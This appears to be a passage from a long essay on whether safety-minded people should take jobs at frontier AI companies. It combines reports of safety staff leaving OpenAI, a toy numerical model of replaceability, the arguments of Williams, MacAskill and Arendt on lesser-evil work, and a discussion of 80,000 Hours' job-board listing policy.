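The best-known count of departing safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI and only about 16 remained. He said people had given up individually rather than as a coordinated protest. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. The count is one former employee's estimate from an unusually turbulent year, so it is a poor guide to normal turnover.

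In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned. OpenAI then dissolved the team, though Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. A candidate who expects to leave should therefore allow for the possibility that the post won't survive in its old form, as well as the possibility that it will go to someone indifferent to safety.

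People who leave may take their concern for safety with them. Collin Burns, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and later worked at Anthropic and briefly at the US testing agency. Kokotajlo thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and had learned useful things there, but he regretted not leaving sooner. He warned those who remained about groupthink, because what seems reasonable inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives.

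More safety staff left OpenAI in 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches, resigned in the autumn and published an essay accusing the company of taking too little care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Johannes Heidecke, its safety chief, had already left, and OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was working more with external evaluators and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

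Companies often don't announce who takes over from a departing researcher, so outsiders can seldom compare the two. Saachi Jain was leading OpenAI's safety systems when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If she took over Heidecke's responsibilities, his departure didn't stop OpenAI from holding back a model, though the company was under heavy outside pressure at the time.

Public resignations are also misleading evidence of how motivation changes. Coxon was still concerned after three years at two AI companies, and Robinson evidently still cared when he left. But someone who gradually stops worrying has no reason to publish an essay about it, so the people who write resignation letters are mostly those whose motivation lasted. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues lost theirs.

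### An estimate over four years

The model can show how much a shrinking motivation gap and early departure matter. Suppose the candidate and an indifferent replacement each have a competence of 1, and the job's discretion stays at 20. The competence term is then zero, and a motivation gap of 0.8 gives the candidate an advantage of 16 a year. This is also the average over four years if the gap doesn't shrink and the candidate stays.

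If the gap falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the second, third and fourth years, the average drops to 10. Suppose also that the candidate has a 25% chance of leaving at the end of each year, and that a successor would be no different from the original replacement. The advantage is then zero after the candidate leaves.

| Year | Motivation gap | Advantage if the candidate is still there | Chance of still being there | Expected advantage |
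|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 16 | 100% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12 | 75% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 8 | 56% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 42% | 1.7 |

The average is now 7.8, slightly less than half the original estimate, and just over half of the total comes from the first year. On its own, the shrinking gap takes 6.0 off the average of 16, a little more than the 5.1 that a 25% chance of leaving takes off if the gap stays at 0.8. The chance of leaving would have to be about 31% a year to have the same effect as the shrinking gap.

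Both rates are invented. Kokotajlo's count implies that nearly half of one group left within months, while Todd's estimates imply that only 2% to 10% of effective altruists reduce their involvement each year. These two figures aren't comparable, because a person can leave a job without giving up the cause.

The successor's values could matter more than either rate. If the gap in concern for safety between the candidate and the original replacement shrank because the candidate came to care less, and the replacement would have stayed indifferent, the four-year average depends on what happens to the job after the candidate leaves.

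| After the candidate leaves | Average advantage over four years |
|---|---|
| Someone who cares almost as much (0.7) takes over | 12.2 |
| Someone indifferent takes over | 7.8 |
| The company abolishes the post | 4.6 |
| Someone who cuts corners (−0.6) takes over | 4.0 |

If the successor cares about safety, the average is higher than the 10 the candidate would achieve by staying all four years with fading motivation. A candidate who is losing interest may therefore do more good by helping to recruit such a successor than by staying on. As with officials a government removes, the outcome is worst when the departure itself leads managers to choose someone more compliant.

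The estimate also assumes that every year matters equally and that a new employee has as much discretion as an experienced one. But executives may start to trust a testing lead only after a year or two. If discretion rises from 5 to 15, 25 and 35 over the four years, it still averages 20, but the candidate has the most discretion when the gap is smallest. The average advantage then falls from 10 to 7.5 without departures, and from 7.8 to 4.8 with them.

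None of these figures accounts for what the candidate gives up. If nonprofit research would be worth 12 a year, a constant gap leaves a net gain of 4 a year. With the shrinking gap, the net gain is 4 in the first year and zero in the second, followed by losses of 4 and 8. A candidate who returned to the research after two years would gain 4 in total, while one who stayed for all four would lose 8. This assumes that the job hasn't also made the candidate's research less valuable. That assumption is more plausible if the gap shrank because the replacement would have come to care about safety.

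If a candidate plans to leave after two years, their motivation may have faded by then, along with their willingness to go. Before starting the job, they would be sensible to write down their reasons for leaving, give them to someone outside the company and agree on a date to review them together.

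## Taking a harmful job so that someone less careful does not

In the earlier example of a capabilities role, the candidate did 6 units of harm and an indifferent replacement would have done 9.5. That difference counts in favour of taking the job, but many people would hesitate to do harm themselves even if someone else would otherwise do more. Philosophers disagree about whether this hesitation is reasonable.

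### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job strains the family, which includes small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man says the laboratory will exist either way. If George declines, the post will certainly go to a contemporary with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

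Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Williams says that, under utilitarianism, George should obviously accept the job, and he thinks this answer is wrong. He blames the idea of negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George should take part in work he opposes because another man is keen to do it, and he might have no reason to if the other man were lazy. Williams argues that a person's deepest commitments are what their life is about. If George is expected to set his aside whenever someone else's plans change which action produces the most well-being, he is cut off from his own actions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

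Williams doesn't claim that choosing the lesser harm is always wrong. In a companion case, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should do it. His argument about George doesn't depend on how bad George would feel, since he thinks a consistent utilitarian should ignore such feelings. It also doesn't depend on the example George would set, because George isn't a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds.

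Williams thus accepts that less harm would follow if George took the job (in the model's terms, V₁ is higher than V₂). But he denies that this settles what George should do, so learning more about the replacement hire can't answer his objection. Few real candidates know, as the older chemist does, who is next in line and how that person would behave. George would also reduce harm mainly by getting less done, so the benefit would last only as long as his employer tolerated his reluctance.

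### An engineer who emits no more than her replacement

In his 2013 paper on replaceability, MacAskill replied to Williams that it is often better to earn money to donate in a well-paid but morally controversial career, such as oil, arms or some kinds of finance, than in an innocuous career that pays less. He excluded "reprehensible" work such as drug dealing. His claim was about what people have most altruistic reason to do, which may differ from what they are obliged to do.

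MacAskill imagined Sophie, the graduate from his charity example, working as an engineer at a petrochemical company whose carbon dioxide emissions slightly harm everyone in the world. If Sophie declined the job, someone else would do it, so she makes people worse off only if her work causes more emissions than her replacement's would. He thought this unlikely because Sophie, unlike the typical petroleum engineer, cares about the harm and might even find ways to emit less. Nobody would then be worse off, and the people her donations help would be better off. He thought the world's poorest people, if they were well informed, would all ask her to take the job. He compared her to Jim, whose victim would have died anyway, rather than to a surgeon who kills one patient to give the organs to five others.

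The argument's weakest premise is that Sophie would cause no more emissions than her replacement. In his charity example, MacAskill assumed that an employer with good selection criteria hires the better worker. An oil company with good criteria would do the same, and the better worker would help it produce more. Sophie also needs a high salary to donate, and companies seldom promote engineers who hold back production.

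The model gives a rough estimate of how much discretion she would need to do no more harm than an indifferent replacement. With the figures from the capabilities role, she does 0.5 units more harm than he would if she has no discretion. She breaks even when her discretion, d, reaches about 0.6, so a little freedom is enough if he is nearly as able as she is. If his competence is 0.8 instead of 0.95, she needs a d of 2.5, which an engineer with production targets may not have.

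### When the harm falls on different people

Some risks from AI, like the harm from carbon dioxide emissions, fall on everyone. A candidate who makes human extinction slightly less likely improves everyone's prospects. But an AI model can also help a criminal rob a particular hospital, and two engineers who make different choices may expose different people to that kind of harm. A candidate who does less damage overall than the replacement could therefore still hurt someone the replacement would not have.

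MacAskill considered this problem through the example of a trader who speculates on wheat, which makes its price less stable for the global poor. She would make different trades from her replacement, so different people would suffer. MacAskill thought the job could still be justified because the trader doesn't intend the harm. She wants money to give away, and would earn it harmlessly if she could make as much that way.

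If the trader does less harm than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. If she does at least as much harm, he compares her to someone who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, foreseeing that some civilians will die. In that second case, the good must be much larger than the harm. He doubts it would be right to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians.

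The trolley comparison is the important one for AI because it doesn't depend on donations. MacAskill says the trader would have an ethical reason to take the harmful job even if it paid no more than an innocuous one. A capabilities engineer who is more careful than the next hire could make the same argument. But unlike a trolley, the replacement hire chooses to take the job, and the company chooses to offer it. Williams's objection applies because the comparison treats other people's decisions as fixed facts to which the candidate must adjust.

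The distinction between intended and foreseen harm separates the engineer from George. George's laboratory does weapons research, while the engineer wants a more capable model and would be horrified by a catastrophe. Still, the company pays the engineer to increase the model's capability, which is the source of the danger. The engineer's work is therefore more closely connected to the harm than the trader's work is to the price of bread.

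MacAskill later helped write a more cautious account, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which first appeared in 2017. The article argues that pursuing a career whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater. Such a job can do hidden harm even when someone else would have taken it. It can damage the reputation of the candidate and their friends, weaken the candidate's character, and make the work more acceptable to people who won't use it for good. The estimated benefits are also probably too high, because the options that look best are often the ones people have overestimated. The article adds that only 24% of the philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, so it would be rash to ignore other moral views.

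The article gives rough thresholds, based on its authors' impression of the philosophical literature. Many people think serious harm becomes permissible when the benefits are about 100 times larger. When the harm is only a side effect, a ratio of two to five may be enough. A candidate who does 6 units of harm to prevent 9.5 has a ratio of about 1.6, which is below both thresholds. These thresholds were set with donations in mind more than careful engineering, but meeting them takes much more than being no worse than the next person.

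### Schindler and Engels

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for Nazi soldiers. Schindler used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks the harm rules out such a career must explain why people admire Schindler. The 2017 article also cites Schindler, but as an exception for emergencies.

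Unlike an ordinary employee, Schindler controlled the factories, so he could reduce their output and protect the people who worked in them. In the model, he had enormous discretion. Most of the good he did came from saving people whom a replacement would probably have let die, and he knew who they were. His case is a convincing counterexample to the claim that working for an evil organisation is always wrong, but it gives little support to an engineer who expects to be somewhat more careful than the next hire.

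MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but thinks many people are not in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the job, especially students who are still working out what they believe. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may object to working for an oil company only because people who do so usually damage the climate. If taking the job would help the climate, her own values give her a reason to drop the objection. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

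The point about students does little to help a candidate with strong safety motivation, who already has a relevant commitment. The point about mistakes depends on what the commitment is. Williams asked how far a person's objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. Similarly, a candidate who objects to anyone building dangerous AI loses no integrity by taking a job that actually reduces the danger. But a candidate who objects to building it personally is in George's position, and no discovery about the replacement hire will change that. MacAskill's concession about George makes sense only if George objects to doing weapons research himself, because otherwise he would be as mistaken as the climate campaigner.

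### Arendt on the lesser evil

The political theorist Hannah Arendt examined a similar argument in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, which The Montreal Review has republished. Defendants who had served the Nazi state said that somebody else would have done the same work if they had refused. Arendt agreed that this can be true of a bureaucracy, which has to be able to replace any official. But a court tries a person, and it can ask why he became or remained a cog in the machine, a question he can't answer by showing that the work would have gone ahead anyway.

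Others said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Arendt thought this might have made political sense if anyone had overthrown Hitler, or even tried to, very early on. But the people who said it were mostly civil servants, not conspirators, and the regime could not have survived without their expertise. She wrote that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." The regime also used the argument. It introduced measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

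The model has the weakness that Arendt described. Suppose a company makes the capabilities role more harmful every year, so that the candidate's value falls from −6 to −12 to −18 and the replacement's from −9.5 to −15.5 to −21.5. The candidate's advantage stays at 3.5, although the harm the candidate does has tripled. Someone who asks only whether the next person would be worse will never find a reason to leave. A candidate who had set a limit of 10 units of harm beforehand would have left after the first year.

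Arendt was writing mainly about totalitarian rule, under which anyone in public life became implicated in the regime's crimes. Staff at an AI company can resign, criticise their employer and campaign for stricter laws, and many of them believe their work does good, so her moral judgment of Nazi officials doesn't carry over to them. Her factual point may still apply, because a company can depend on the skills of people who each think they are easy to replace.

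### If every careful person reasons the same way

Arendt also asked readers to imagine what would happen to such a government if enough people refused to support it. Suppose a company has 40 capabilities posts. It would hire all 40 careful people who apply, and it has 20 indifferent applicants in reserve. As before, a careful employee is worth −6, an indifferent one −9.5 and an empty post zero.

| Careful people who refuse | Careful staff | Indifferent staff | Empty posts | Total value |
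|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −240 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 | −275 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −310 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | −250 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 | −190 |

If the other 39 accept, a careful person who refuses leaves the post to someone indifferent, which adds 3.5 units of harm. Each of the 40 can therefore be right that accepting does less harm than refusing. Yet if they all accept, they give the company a full staff, and it does 240 units of harm, compared with 190 if they had all refused.

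Once 20 people have refused, the company has no replacements left, so each further refusal leaves a post empty and prevents 6 units of harm. Harm is greatest when exactly half refuse, because the company then fills every post and half the staff are indifferent. A boycott does better than universal acceptance only if at least 32 of the 40 join it.

These results depend on how many other people could do the work. With 40 indifferent applicants in reserve, a complete boycott leads to 380 units of harm, and a careful person does better to accept the job, however many other careful people refuse. But if the indifferent applicants were only half as competent, each would be worth −5 and do less harm than a careful employee, so even a single refusal would help. Arendt's civil servants, with their expert knowledge, may have been in this position.

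One candidate's counterfactual impact doesn't change just because other people are reasoning the same way. Someone who decides privately and influences nobody should take the others' decisions as given and estimate whether the company still has anyone in reserve. But counterfactual impact includes what other people do as a result, which matters for a famous researcher if others would follow them out, or for an employee who can join an agreement under which everyone leaves once enough people have signed. A careers adviser who can persuade all 40 should compare −240 with −190 instead of looking only at the 3.5 units at stake in one post.

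Some people believe they should follow whatever rule would be best if everyone followed it, so they might refuse the job even when they expect no one else to refuse. This is a moral position about fairness or complicity, and a candidate who holds it should accept that refusing alone makes the outcome slightly worse in this example.

### What a public job board should recommend

80,000 Hours runs a public job board, so its choice of listings affects many candidates. Geoffrey Miller asked why the board still advertised jobs at companies that he believes are imposing a risk of extinction on humanity, in a comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an EA Forum post about a new YouTube channel. Another commenter replied that the companies would fill the roles regardless, so it was better to have safety-conscious people in them. Miller thought it was unethical to try to do good by working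 inside an industry he considered evil and reckless.

The commenter's argument would also support taking a capabilities role if the candidate was a little more careful than the next hire. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, did not go that far. In replies collected in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the board's policy is not to list capabilities roles at frontier AI companies. It also would not list a job it thought was net harmful in the hope that a user would do less harm than somebody else, which Barnes considered "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger," or a job that people would have to do badly to do good. It might list a job in which the average entrant would make the world worse but a user of the board would make it better, although he couldn't immediately think of an example.

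In the model, Barnes requires V₁ to be greater than zero, while the commenter's argument requires only that V₁ be greater than V₂. The table applies Barnes's policy to three jobs from the earlier calculations, each with an indifferent replacement.

| Job | Candidate's value | Replacement's value | Candidate's advantage | Would the board list it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety role, useful dictated work | 26 | 9.5 | 16.5 | Yes |
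| Safety role, harmful dictated work | 6 | −9.5 | 15.5 | Possibly |
| Capabilities role | −6 | −9.5 | 3.5 | No |

The second job is the kind that Barnes said the board might list. The rule against doing a job badly also fits the model, because working less competently in a harmful job never brings the total above zero. The rule would exclude George, who would contribute only by working less zealously than the other chemist.

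By refusing to list the capabilities role, the board gives up an advantage of 3.5 in each case where a careful user would have replaced someone indifferent. That seems a reasonable loss for a public board to accept, because it can't check who applies and the hidden harms in the 2017 article could easily exceed 3.5. Even the second job is risky to advertise, because a user there does good only by choosing the helpful option more than 75% of the time. A user who cares just as much but is right only 60% of the time is worth −6, the same as the careful person in the capabilities role.

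The board hasn't always followed this policy. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours said its core reason for listing non-safety roles at AI companies was that even these could be the best career step for some readers. Remmelt, who had earlier argued against technical safety jobs at these companies, quoted this statement. Barnes has since said that the board also leaves out some OpenAI jobs described as safety work, because it isn't confident that they are.

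Miller and Barnes disagree mainly about whether V₁ is positive. Miller sees no serious reason to think that anyone can reliably align superhuman AI. If nobody can, he argues, safety research at these companies only gives people a false sense of security and encourages further development. In that case, Barnes's policy would require the board to remove most of those jobs. The commenter who defended the listings thought alignment was possible, perhaps by using aligned AI systems to help align more powerful ones. Technical progress could narrow that disagreement, but it would not answer Miller's other objection, that people shouldn't work in a reckless industry even to improve it. That objection is closer to George's reason for refusing.

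Another commenter accepted that someone might do good by taking a harmful job that would otherwise go to a worse candidate, but thought an adviser who recommended a job for that reason would have to say so very clearly. The commenter doubted that a public job board could be clear enough, particularly one that presents its listings as handpicked ways to help. Readers who object to doing harmful work themselves need to know that the adviser considers the job harmful before they decide whether to apply.
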